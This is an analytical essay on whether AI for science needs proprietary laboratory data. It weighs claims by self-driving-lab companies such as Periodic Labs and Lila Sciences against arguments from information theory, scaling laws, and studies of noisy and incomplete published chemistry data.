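# Proprietary experimental data as the missing ingredient for scientific AI

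## The claim and the people who make it

In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry out most of them, and the results guide the next choice. Several companies now build these laboratories to improve artificial intelligence as well as to do science. Their founders argue that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have already learned from nearly everything useful on the internet. The founders say these models will not make scientific discoveries until they also learn from large volumes of new experimental data.

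Periodic Labs, a Californian company that works on new materials, launched with this argument on 30 September 2025. "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient," its co-founder Liam Fedus wrote in a statement quoted by Maginative in *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*, adding that new knowledge comes "when ideas are found to be consistent with reality". Each run of the company's laboratories can yield gigabytes of data that nobody else has, including results from failed attempts. Midha (2025) wrote in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that the best models had trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens of text and that the internet "has been exhausted". A token is the unit of text or data that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

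Lila Sciences, which works across biology, chemistry and materials, makes the same case more boldly. In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (January 2026), its chief technology officer, Andy Beam, wrote that AI needs "a new source of tokens: one that is evergreen, information-dense, and verifiable", and that science is that source. Beam puts the whole internet at about 15 trillion tokens and Midha puts it at 10 trillion, but neither explains the count. The argument depends only on the supply being finite and mostly used, not on which figure is right.

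### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. This produces a powerful autocomplete system but not yet an assistant.

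Post-training adapts a pretrained model to a particular use. Fedus, who ran post-training at OpenAI, described the early method in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished as *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. His team collected examples of good answers, then asked people which of two answers they preferred. They trained a second model to predict those preferences and used its scores as the reward that the chatbot was trained to maximise. Such a reward can reflect friendliness and style, but not whether a sum is right. Developers later added verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks of correctness. For instance, a programming task might come with software tests that fail until the model changes the code correctly, and training reinforces whatever the model did to make them pass.

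Verifiable rewards are easy to obtain in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, and AI has advanced fastest there. In its report on Fedus, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), 机器之心 contrasts mathematics with the question of whether an alloy will crack at high temperature, which no formal system can settle. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the same difficulty in medicine and biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

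Periodic wants laboratory experiments to supply the missing check. It starts with a model pretrained by someone else and continues the pretraining on data from its own simulations and experiments, a step developers call mid-training. It then applies reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, with physical measurements as the final test. Fedus describes this approach as "Nature is our RL environment".

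### One cycle of the laboratory

Suppose the goal is a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. The best one at ordinary pressure works up to about 135 kelvin, according to Fedus's co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk. A language model reads the literature, proposes a compound and runs quantum-mechanical simulations to estimate whether its atoms would hold together. A robot mixes powders of existing materials and heats them in a furnace. Cubuk compares the skill this takes to that of a coffee-making robot at San Francisco airport. Instruments then identify what formed and measure how it behaves, and software compares the measurements with the prediction, treating the measurements as correct where the two disagree.

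The results can now reach the model in two ways, and much of the dispute is about the difference between them. Someone can give the model results as input while it plans the next experiment. These in-context results don't change the model's weights. Or the company can train on the results, so that the next version of the model starts out with information the current one had to be given. Lila Sciences plans to train on its results, and its *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes every hypothesis, design, result and interpretation as material for the next model.

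Real laboratories don't follow this cycle exactly. R&D World reported that at Radical AI, a New York company with a similar plan, robots make every sample, but some mechanical testing is only semi-automatic and scientists still guide the analysis.

### Three claims in one argument

Midha moves in a few sentences from running out of text on the internet to the need to "close the loop between hypothesis and reality". These are different problems, the first a shortage of training material and the second a shortage of experimental tests. An autonomous laboratory would relieve both, which may be why the people building such laboratories seldom separate them. They often add a third claim without identifying it as separate, that the resulting data will be private and will favour whoever holds it.

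The *training claim* is that models must train on large volumes of new experimental data before they can make discoveries. Cubuk's best argument for it concerns scaling laws, measured regularities in how a model's error falls as data, computing power or model size grows. The error often follows a power law, proportional to N^(−α), where N is the amount of training data and α sets how fast the error falls. Cubuk and Fedus worked on such laws for image models. On tasks unlike the training data, the error still fell as a power law, but sometimes with an exponent so small that the improvement was, in Cubuk's words, "basically useless". As a hypothetical example, four times the data halves the error if α is 0.5, but halving the error takes about a million times the data if α is 0.05. Cubuk concludes that training data should be as close as possible to the problem one wants to solve.

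That is a good argument for relevant data, but it doesn't establish that the exponent for today's language models is small in chemistry or physics. That has to be measured. A clean test would start with two copies of one model, train the first on new laboratory results, and give the second the same results as input, along with the same tools. Both would then predict unseen measurements. The training claim implies that the trained copy predicts better, that its lead grows with more data, and that it still leads after the next general model is released (a large language model trained mainly on public text and code, and not built for one science). A company's report that its model did best on its own benchmark, as Periodic has reported for its Neon model, is much weaker evidence. The claim would be in doubt if general models made discoveries without such training and laboratories then confirmed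 them.

The weaker *feedback claim* is that discovery needs experiments to test ideas, whether or not any model ever trains on the results. Cubuk argues that a person shut in a room with no chance to try things and correct them won't discover anything important either. In its weakest form the claim is close to a truism, since nobody will accept a new superconductor until someone has measured it. The version worth testing is about how many rounds of trial and correction a model needs. It would gain support if a model's proposals mostly failed at first and improved steadily as results came in, and lose support if first proposals succeeded so often that the experiment was a formality. A university group with a furnace and a subscription to a general model could meet the need for feedback without owning any training data.

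The *ownership claim* is that the decisive data will be private and will favour whoever holds it. Sachin Maini, an analyst at Contrary Research, makes this claim explicitly in *Periodic Labs* (2026), writing that each cycle widens a dataset that competitors "cannot buy or scrape" and that the advantage compounds. The claim would gain support if a holder of private data kept a lasting lead in blind challenges, where entrants predict measurements they have not seen, over rivals with similar models and computing power. It would be undermined if public collections served equally well or if rivals could repeat the crucial measurements cheaply.

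AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows why the claims need to be separated. Fedus cites it as proof that data matters, because it learned from structures that biologists had gathered over decades. That supports the training claim, at least for specialised models. But the structures were in a public archive, so if anything AlphaFold is evidence against the ownership claim.

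The ownership claim could also be true even if the training claim is false. A company with valuable private records might let a general model look them up instead of training a model on them. Fedus thinks this falls short. He says a model trained on the records has "a richer, deeper understanding of the material" than one that retrieves them. If he is right, the training claim is much stronger, but if retrieval works about as well, a company with good records needs only access to somebody else's model.

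### Who holds which version

Fedus and Cubuk hold the feedback claim most firmly. Fedus gave their reasons for building a laboratory as "noisy data, no negative results, and you need the ability to act". The first two reasons are complaints about training data, and the third is part of the feedback claim. A negative result is an experiment that did not work as hoped, and scientists seldom publish one. One of the founders' engineers collected published values for a single material property and found that they spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those numbers can at best reproduce the spread. Cubuk says published values of formation enthalpy, the energy involved in assembling a compound's atoms, are so noisy that a model trained on them can't usefully predict the next compound.

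Since the launch, Fedus has softened the training claim. In *AI for Atoms* (2026), an April interview on the No Priors podcast, he explained that Periodic builds on openly available models already trained on tens of trillions of tokens, and that these models can learn a particular area of chemistry from relatively few new examples. That is a weaker requirement than a second internet. He added that the experimental data was "not just like a pool of data" but part of an active loop. But he also said that Periodic had made its greatest advances where it had abundant data, so he hasn't given up the training claim.

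By October 2026 Fedus was arguing that even a superintelligent system with access to all human knowledge would be stuck thinking if it couldn't run experiments, 机器之心 reported. This is the strongest form of the feedback claim, and it doesn't depend on a shortage of text. According to the same interview, though, soon after Periodic set up its small first laboratory, its scientists said they couldn't make sense of all the data and needed help, so for a time the company was short of interpretation. Fedus also found that results without context were nearly worthless, because nobody could tell what an old simulation had been for or whether it had succeeded. The company tried having scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, which they disliked, and settled on voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

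Beam makes the training claim in its strongest form, and the phrase "proprietary scientific corpus" in his essay implies the ownership claim too. He appeals to what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that general methods which learn from data at scale tend to beat attempts to write human expertise into a program. His comparison with the internet needs some care, because the number of tokens in Lila's corpus is not a count of experimental facts. According to Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, the corpus had passed 10 trillion tokens by July 2026 and consists of reasoning traces that experiments have verified. A reasoning trace is text that a model produces while working through a problem, so one measurement may account for many tokens.

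Latent Space also asked Beam why a company that has the data needs the model, a question from the biotechnology founder Sri Kosuri. The worry is that a company that must measure nearly everything to train a model will already have its answers. Beam replied that coding models got better partly because they were also trained on Shakespeare and recipes for carnitas. He expects learning to transfer in science too, so that experiments in one field improve predictions in another. Lila's whole plan depends on such transfer. Periodic's founders are more guarded, and Fedus doubts that a model trained on quantum-scale materials would help much with fluid flow. Maini lists weak transfer among the company's main risks, because it would leave Periodic with a set of narrow tools instead of one model that keeps improving.

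The investors' case deserves less weight because they have a financial interest in Periodic. Midha is a partner at a16z, the venture capital firm that led the company's $300 million founding round. He also conducted the interview in which Fedus and Cubuk explained their reasoning most fully. His own evidence comes from early 2025, when he was a visiting scientist at Stanford and found leading models "objectively terrible" at analyzing data from physics experiments. But those models are nearly two years old, and poor analysis of existing data doesn't show that a robotic laboratory is the remedy. Fedus's explanation was that nobody had trained the models for the task, which is an equally good reason to try ordinary post-training on public data.

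Newer ventures divide along the same lines. Jeff Dean, long Google's best-known engineer, announced Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three colleagues. Their approach is "to automate the experimental loop", as Dean wrote in the thread excerpted in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*. They will begin with machine learning experiments, which run on computers. Radical Ventures, one of the company's investors, says on its page *Discovery Loop* that work in the physical world will come later. Dean's announcement relies on the feedback claim and doesn't mention private laboratory data.

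Prometheus, the engineering company of Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, is much closer to Lila. Its founders say there is no "Internet of manufacturing data", according to Axios's *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). In NDTV's *Jeff Bezos AI startup Prometheus seeks to build artificial general engineer*, Bezos argues that reading a thousand books on gymnastics would not make him a good gymnast. Axios also mentions a reported plan to buy old industrial companies and feed their data to Prometheus, which would put the ownership claim into practice. The founders declined to discuss it. Bezos and Dean both invested in Periodic, so their agreement with its founders is not quite independent support.

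Medra, a smaller company that builds robotic biology laboratories, said in 2025 that science "must first overcome the problem of data scarcity". A year later its founder, Michelle Lee, said in a company announcement that leading models were getting better at predicting new molecules and that the bottleneck was moving to checking those predictions. Medra, which sells experiments whichever claim is true, had moved from the training claim to the feedback claim. PhAI Labs, another smaller company, keeps the training claim but says models lack a different kind of data, a record of the research process that includes why a scientist dropped a hypothesis or which result changed the direction of the work. The company plans to record such judgements and train on them, according to 机器之心's *从Chat、Code到Discovery，AI开始学着做科学家* (2026).

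### Two kinds of doubter

Some doubters agree that scientific AI needs feedback from experiments but reject the claim that it needs to be trained on proprietary data. They think a capable general model can already do the work if it has good tools and the results of ordinary experiments, and that each new model release makes a special training set harder to justify. In their view, any competent laboratory can test the model's ideas.

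Others think that neither data nor models are the main limit. Andrew White, co-founder of FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, builds AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. He finds that the bottleneck is often mundane logistics, according to the summary of Latent Space's *Automating Science* (2026). Biology also limits the pace. When Latent Space asked Beam how long his data takes to collect, he said it ultimately depends on the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which nobody can speed up.

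## The theoretical argument: can reasoning over text replace experiment?

The founders usually make their case in interviews, where its steps run together. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The supply of text is finite, and models have already trained on most of it.
2. On many open scientific questions, several hypotheses fit the existing record equally well.
3. Only a new measurement can separate such hypotheses.
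4. Therefore models need new measurements.

The conclusion is ambiguous because a model could need a measurement either to train on or to read while it works. The training claim requires the first interpretation, but the premises give no reason to prefer it.

### What finite text can still yield

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to show that reasoning over a finite supply of text can't replace experiment. Let W be the facts a scientist wants to know, T the written record, and Z anything a model works out from T alone. Then I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; T), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. However long the model reasons, its conclusions can't contain more information about those facts than the text did.

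That is a ceiling, and today's models may be far below it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at board games without studying any human play. The rules already implied everything it learned, but extracting it took a great deal of computation. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's error curve during training and its final error. Computation can raise epiplexity even when it adds no information in the classical sense. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a similar distinction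 between more search, which can expose what is implicit in fixed data, and observation and intervention, which supply new empirical input.

So Beam's statement that the field has "largely exhausted" the internet describes how much text models have read, not how much they could still work out from it. But chemistry is harder than chess in one important way, because the chemical literature leaves many questions open, whereas the rules of chess settle every question about the game.

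### Questions the record leaves open

Suppose two crystal structures, A and B, could each explain everything published about a compound. By Bayes' rule, a rational reader's odds on A against B after reading the record R are:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(R | A) / P(R | B)

If the record is equally probable under both structures, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Further thought can only change the prior odds, perhaps by favouring the simpler structure. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Fedus calls this "epistemic uncertainty" and says it doesn't collapse until someone runs an experiment.

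Favouring simplicity can also mislead. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) had two general models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, look for an unknown equation by choosing measurements over 12 rounds. The true curve fell smoothly except for a narrow peak covering 7% of one input's range, and the starting data missed the peak. Curves with and without a peak could both fit those data, but the scoring rule penalised extra parameters and so favoured the smooth ones. Neither model recovered the peak without measuring inside it. Sonnet found the right equation in all 10 trials in which it measured at three or more positions across the peak.

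Sonnet's weights didn't change during those trials. It received each round's measurements as text, so it needed the measurements but did not need to train on them. This was a toy problem with three inputs, and superconductors may be different. Still, one such case shows that the training claim doesn't follow from the premises.

An older example involved real organisms. Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King helped build in the 2000s, studied yeast genes. It stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran the experiments with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Adam depended on experimental feedback and had no language model.

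The argument therefore supports the feedback claim wherever the record supports competing hypotheses equally well. The training claim also depends on the premise that results stored in a model's weights are more useful than the same results supplied in context.

### How much one experiment teaches

The standard measure for comparing experiments by how much we are likely to learn from each is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to Lindley's work in 1956. It is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. The expected information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy afterwards, weighting each possible result by its probability.

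Suppose a compound could have any of eight structures, all equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An error-free yes-or-no test that rules out half the candidates leaves four equally likely structures, or 2 bits, so it provides 1 bit of information. Three such tests identify the structure.

Now suppose the test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. After one result, each of the four favoured structures has a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.05. The entropy is now about 2.72 bits, so the test has supplied only about 0.28 bits of information. It takes nearly four such tests to match one clean test.

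An instrument might record gigabytes about the sample, but it can't supply more than 3 bits about which of the eight structures the compound has. A large file may help with other questions too, though much of it will usually repeat what is already known. Beam accepts this, and told Latent Space that his own genome adds only "a couple kilobytes" to a reference genome. That figure is too low, since human genomes differ at millions of positions, but the difference is still tiny compared with the raw output of a sequencing machine. Periodic's gigabytes per run are therefore a poor measure of how much it learns.

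Lila's 10 trillion tokens should be discounted in the same way, because an experiment that returns only pass or fail adds at most one bit about the world to a reasoning trace, however long the trace is. The trace may still be worth training on. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that the data processing inequality applies only to closed systems, so model-generated text can help when an outside signal, such as a laboratory result, shapes it. Any new information about the world still comes from that signal.

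In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured information gain on real biological data. Each problem was a yes-or-no hypothesis, for example that a certain drug raises a gene's activity in a certain cell line, so there was at most 1 bit to learn. A program chose which of 16 related experiments to reveal first. Choosing at random gained 0.023 bits on average, and the best model that simply picked one gained 0.062. A procedure that estimated each experiment's expected information gain gained 0.155 bits, almost seven times as much as random choice. Its advantage varied by field, and on the drug data it was statistically tied with the best general models.

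A program can calculate expected information gain only over the hypotheses on its list, which is a serious limitation. In Cang's trials, GPT-6.1-Sol usually measured near where its leading equations differed most, even though the difference was typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement. It measured inside the peak in only 1 of 32 trials, whereas random sampling would have done so in about 82%. Similarly, a laboratory could gain all 3 bits of information about which of its eight candidate structures is correct, even though the compound's true structure is not on the list.

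Asking more models may not supply the ninth structure. For *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised that only to 3.6. These counts rely on an automatic measure of text similarity, which can miss small differences that matter to a chemist.

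A test can also be informative without being useful. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) separates information gain from the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision. If four of the eight structures can't superconduct, telling those four apart could provide 2 bits of information without changing what a laboratory looking for superconductors does next.

### How error falls as data grows

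Scaling laws apply to whole datasets rather than single experiments. Under the power law behind Cubuk's argument, halving the error requires multiplying the data by 2^(1/α), where α is the law's exponent. The exponents below are illustrative and do not come from any laboratory.

| Exponent α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | about 10 times as much |

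If a laboratory has collected data for one year and continues at the same rate, halving its model's error will take about ten years in total if α = 0.3, but about a thousand if α = 0.1. Even if better robots increased output tenfold, the second case would still require roughly a century of work. Cubuk speaks of spending "centuries" on a task whose exponent is too small. The training claim therefore depends heavily on α, which researchers have to measure for each kind of problem.

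The formula also assumes that the new data is as good and as varied as the old. Noisy measurements limit how low the measured error can go, and if the instrument is biased, more measurements of the same kind won't lower that limit much. According to Cubuk, existing superconductivity datasets are so noisy that training on them usually doesn't help. This is a good reason to build a laboratory that measures carefully, but not necessarily a very large one.

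### In the weights or in context

A model trained on a company's results learns patterns that run through many experiments, but it may lose individual numbers. If the company supplies the results in context instead, every number is available exactly as recorded, but the model must interpret the results again each time and can process only a limited amount at once.

For a single problem, putting the data in the model's context should usually be better than training on it. A few hundred measurements of one alloy fit easily, and the model can use a new result within minutes, without another training run. Training becomes more attractive when a company has many related problems, because the company pays for it only once. If training costs C and saves s on each problem, it pays for itself after C/s problems.

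A stated fact, such as a compound's melting point, is easy to look up, but tacit skill is harder to supply in context because retrieval can't find what nobody has written down. Bisht and colleagues give examples from research on solid electrolytes, which carry ions inside a battery. Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to leave unwanted by-products, and which conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample more than the material. A few written rules may not capture how an expert recognises a suspicious curve.

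This is the best theoretical case for the training claim, but it is a case for recording laboratory practice rather than collecting a large volume of finished measurements. Bisht and colleagues recommend video of procedures with experts' annotations, much like the recordings that Periodic's scientists disliked making.

Igoe and colleagues provide some evidence that training can teach a skill that context alone does not. They showed a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, experimental results one at a time. When it answered without written reasoning, it changed its beliefs by about eight times as much as the results justified. After training on published results, it changed them by close to the right amount, and did so more accurately than the leading general models. However, the trained model was no better than the others when asked directly to pick an experiment. The improvement came when a separate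 calculation used its probabilities. All the training data was public, so the study supports training on experimental results, but not on private results in particular.

Models may also make poor use of results in context. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26% of cases. If that is typical, giving a model the right measurement often won't be enough. But the same study found that the underlying model's reasoning ability explained far more of the differences in success than the software around it. A stronger general model might therefore fix the problem, even without training on a private laboratory's data.

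Storing results in weights also makes it harder to control who can see them. Fedus pointed out that a model trained on every document in a company would learn things that only the chief executive may see. A retrieval system can check each employee's permissions, but a company that trains on all its documents has to divide the knowledge among several models.

### Simulation and forgotten connections

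One objection is that physicists already know the equations that govern atoms in ordinary materials, so a computer could in principle solve them and distinguish between the competing hypotheses without an experiment. This works for some questions, and for those questions the premise that only a measurement can answer them is false. Cubuk says that superconductivity suits Periodic partly for this reason. The temperature at which a material starts to superconduct usually depends more on its ideal crystal than on its defects and fine structure, which are much harder to simulate.

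But researchers can't compute exact solutions for most real materials, so they use approximations. Bisht and colleagues note that a common type of quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and returns only a proxy for whether a material is stable. A predicted electrolyte might conduct well as a perfect crystal but badly as a real sample, because ions get stuck at the boundaries between grains. Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli, Lila's chief scientist for physical sciences, told Latent Space that AI for materials had to bridge the gap between computed and actual materials.

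The feedback claim therefore still holds for most practical discoveries, although simulation reduces the number of experiments they need. Simulation weakens the training claim more. Bisht and colleagues, who are sceptical of autonomous AI scientists, recommend using simulators as automatic checks during training. If that works, simulators can provide some of the training signal that the founders want from robots.

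Another objection is that the published record may contain discoveries nobody has noticed. King cites Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected separate research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. No publication had linked the oil directly to the syndrome. A general model trained on both literatures could search for such links on a much larger scale, and Bisht and colleagues accept that models can connect fields in this way.

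Somebody still has to test the idea, so the feedback claim still holds, but the facts needed to propose the idea were public. In the example of the eight structures, suppose a forgotten connection justifiably raises the probability of one structure to 90%, and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy then falls from 3 bits to about 0.75 before anyone runs an experiment.

Ideas that contradict the literature may be harder for models to reach. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern that no crystal could produce under accepted theory. They think a model trained on the consensus would probably have dismissed it. That is speculation, and many human experts were hostile to the finding for years. Shechtman already had the measurement but struggled to get people to believe it, and more conventional data might not have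 helped.

### If you have the data, why do you need the model?

Sri Kosuri's question about the business of machine learning in drug discovery is awkward for any company that plans to train models on its own experiments. Eric Ma, a data scientist at Moderna, describes it as a dilemma in Drug Target Review's *Making science run at the speed of thought*. A company can't run an expensive test often enough to train a good model, but if the test is cheap, it can screen its candidates directly and may not need a model. Ma sees a narrow range of cases in between, where a company already has results from an expensive test or where a method can handle uncertainty well with little data.

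When there are far more candidates than anyone could test, a company might measure 10,000 molecules out of ten million and use a model to rank the rest. The ranking helps only if what the model learned from the sample holds for the other molecules, but the most interesting candidates are often those least like the sample.

In his conversation with Latent Space, Beam agreed that Kosuri's objection is right "when you are narrowly scoped". But he expects a model trained across many sciences to need less data in each one, and sometimes none in a field close to those it was trained on. If he is right, Ma's dilemma becomes much less serious, because cheap experiments in one field would help to replace expensive ones in another.

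Beam's evidence is that Lila's general model often beats models specialised in one field when both have the same number of samples. He could not say which connections between fields produced the improvement. His hosts wondered whether the physics of electrons has much in common with the biology of cells, and the reply was that human scientists in all these fields share language, tools and a way of reasoning. That is plausible, but a model might learn the shared reasoning from public text, so it doesn't follow that a company needs private measurements from every field.

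Igoe and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of transfer by training a model on two of their three areas of biology and testing it on the third. The model still attached sensible probabilities to its answers, but it lost much of its ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones. The probabilities may have held up partly because half the hypotheses in every area were true by design. The experiment is evidence against the idea that breadth can easily stand in for knowledge of a new field, but it covered far fewer areas than Lila works in and can't rule out Beam's bet at a much larger scale.

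### Optimisers and scientists

Some critics accept that AI needs experiments but doubt that an autonomous laboratory does science in the full sense, because it searches for the best score within a set of options that its builders chose. For example, a laboratory might rank samples by the temperature at which they start to superconduct. A sample with a remarkable magnetic property but no superconductivity would score zero, and the software would move on to the next one. If the laboratory had no instrument for measuring magnetism, its data would contain no record of the property for someone to find later, however many more times it ran the same process.

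King similarly distinguishes Adam, which was built around competing explanations, from its successor, Eve, which screened compounds for possible drugs and focused on searching efficiently. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. Modern systems increasingly combine the two approaches, so the objection applies more strongly to some laboratories than to others.

Designers can respond by rewarding surprise. For example, a model could predict every measurement in advance, then investigate the results it got badly wrong, whatever their score. Bisht and colleagues suggest keeping a lasting record of the system's beliefs and adding new hypotheses when anomalies appear. Simpler methods can also help. In Cang's trials, a rule that always measured the middle of the widest untested gap found a point inside the peak in all 32 cases, although Cang had specified which input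 to search.

Lila has put Ken Stanley, a researcher known for work on open-ended search, in charge of a team on machine creativity. Its platform gives up some speed so that models can design experiments nobody planned. When Latent Space asked whether the models already experiment in a fully open-ended way, Beam said "no not yet". Rewarding surprising results is difficult because a faulty furnace also produces them, so a person or a model has to work out which ones are worth another experiment.

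## What the published scientific record leaves out

General models learn most of their chemistry from published papers and databases compiled from them. The founders complain that these sources contain noisy measurements, omit failures and leave out important details. Researchers have audited the sources and found all three defects. A large programme of new experiments may not be the remedy, however, because some of the missing information is already in notebooks and company archives.

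### Noise

Cubuk's main example of noise is formation enthalpy. Chemists use it to judge whether a compound is stable by comparing the compound with the alternatives that the same atoms could form. Reents, Bercx and Pizzi (2026), in *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs*, count a material as stable if its energy is within 25 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom of the best alternative. They put the uncertainty of measured enthalpies at about 25 meV per atom, and possibly above 70 meV when the values come from different databases. Two reputable sources can therefore disagree about a compound's enthalpy by more than the margin used to classify it as stable.

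Reents and colleagues also tested how accurate a model can become with such data. They started with a standard quantum-mechanical approximation, which missed the measured enthalpies by an average of 178 meV per atom. A machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, trained only on better simulations, cut the error to 85 meV. They then trained a small model to predict the remaining difference between calculation and experiment, which reduced the error to 49 meV on compounds outside its training data.

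This result weakens Cubuk's claim that a model trained on published enthalpies can't usefully predict the next compound, since a model that starts from simulations can. But it also supports his complaint about the labels. After correction, the cruder and the better calculations both had errors near 50 meV, which is roughly how closely measurements from different sources agree. Below that level, it is hard to tell whether a new model is better, because any remaining disagreement could come from measurement error.

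Calculations can help find bad measurements. *Machine Learning for Improved Density Functional Theory Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that a model's largest errors often indicate a problem with the experiment or the original calculation. In *Thermochemistry of Furan and Its Derivatives*, Dorofeeva, Ryzhova and Druzhinina checked published values for 43 relatives of furan, a small ring-shaped molecule, against high-accuracy calculations. The calculations confirmed 44% of the values and differed from the rest by roughly 5 to 70 kilojoules per mole. Resolving those disagreements requires new measurements of only about two dozen known compounds.

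Other families of compounds have hardly any measurements. *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026) estimates the conditions under which a material should form. Measured enthalpies for nitrides and phosphides were so scarce that the study had to pool the two families, a total of 98 compounds, to fit one set of corrections. Even after correction, errors in formation enthalpy were the main limit on the accuracy of its predictions.

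Drug researchers have far more data but a similar problem. ChEMBL, a public database, covers more than 2.4 million compounds and is curated manually, according to Practical Fragments' *The limits of published data* (2024). Many of its entries are IC50 values, which give the concentration of a compound that halves the activity of its target, often an enzyme. One laboratory seldom tests enough compounds to train a model, so researchers pool values from many papers. In 2013, *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* estimated that IC50 values varied only about 25% more than Ki values, which measure binding and depend less on how the test is set up. Pooling therefore seemed to add only moderate noise.

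In *Combining IC₅₀ or Kᵢ Values from Different Sources*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) compared the values that different assays (laboratory tests) had given for the same compound and target. They concluded that pooling such values adds significant noise, and they called the practice "distressingly common".

Some of this noise isn't error at all. In the simplest case, a compound competes with the enzyme's normal substrate for the same site, and

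IC50 = Ki × (1 + [S]/Km)

where [S] is the concentration of substrate in the test and Km is a constant for that enzyme and substrate. A laboratory that sets [S] equal to Km will measure an IC50 of twice Ki. One that uses nine times as much substrate will measure ten times Ki. Both laboratories are right, yet their values differ fivefold. Anyone who knows [S] and Km can convert one value into the other, but a database entry without them just looks like a conflicting result. Landrum and Riniker list acidity, temperature, duration and detection technology among the other conditions that vary between papers.

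Matching the recorded conditions makes assays agree considerably more often, but it leaves a smaller dataset. One test is to compare how much more potent each assay finds one compound than a close relative, since some of the assay's own bias should cancel out. With minimal curation, two ChEMBL assays agree on that difference to within a factor of two only about 45% of the time. With extensive curation, they agree 66–79% of the time, and the share of cases in which they are more than tenfold apart falls from 12–15% to 6–8%. Some researchers now screen for such conflicts routinely. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* describes a 2026 model of compounds that block thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme, and reports excluding 49 cases in which the Ki and IC50 values were more than tenfold apart.

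### Missing failures

In the October interview that 机器之心 reported, Fedus also complained, roughly, that "everything you see online worked." Suppose chemists have tried to make a type of compound 1,000 times at 900 °C, with 100 successes, and 50 times at 600 °C, with 25 successes. If they publish only the successes, the literature will contain four recipes at 900 °C for every one at 600 °C. A model trained on those papers will favour 900 °C, even though one in ten attempts works at that temperature and half work at 600 °C. More papers of the same kind won't correct the mistake, because they don't report the number of attempts.

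In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues showed that abandoned experiments could supply some of the missing attempts. They trained a model on reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures, and used it to suggest conditions for making new crystals. When they tested the model with new experiments, its suggestions succeeded more often than the chemists' own choices.

*A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) summarises a 2019 study by Jia and colleagues of metal oxides that chemists grow in hot water with the help of organic molecules called amines. Jia and colleagues found that neither a reagent's popularity nor the chemists' choice of conditions correlated with whether the reaction succeeded. Models trained on randomly chosen reactions also performed better than models trained on a larger set chosen by people.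 Complete lab notebooks wouldn't fix this problem, because they would still record only what their owners thought worth trying. The study is therefore good evidence for running new experiments, but poor evidence that a huge number are needed, since the smaller dataset produced the better models.

Both studies covered narrow families of crystals and used older kinds of model. Nobody knows how many failures go unreported across chemistry, but experimentalists told Sun that it often takes 10 to 30 trials to arrive at a recipe worth publishing. If that were true of the roughly 67,000 recipes that Sun and his former colleagues extracted from papers, between 600,000 and two million attempts would have gone unreported. The real number is probably lower, because many papers reuse a recipe that already works.

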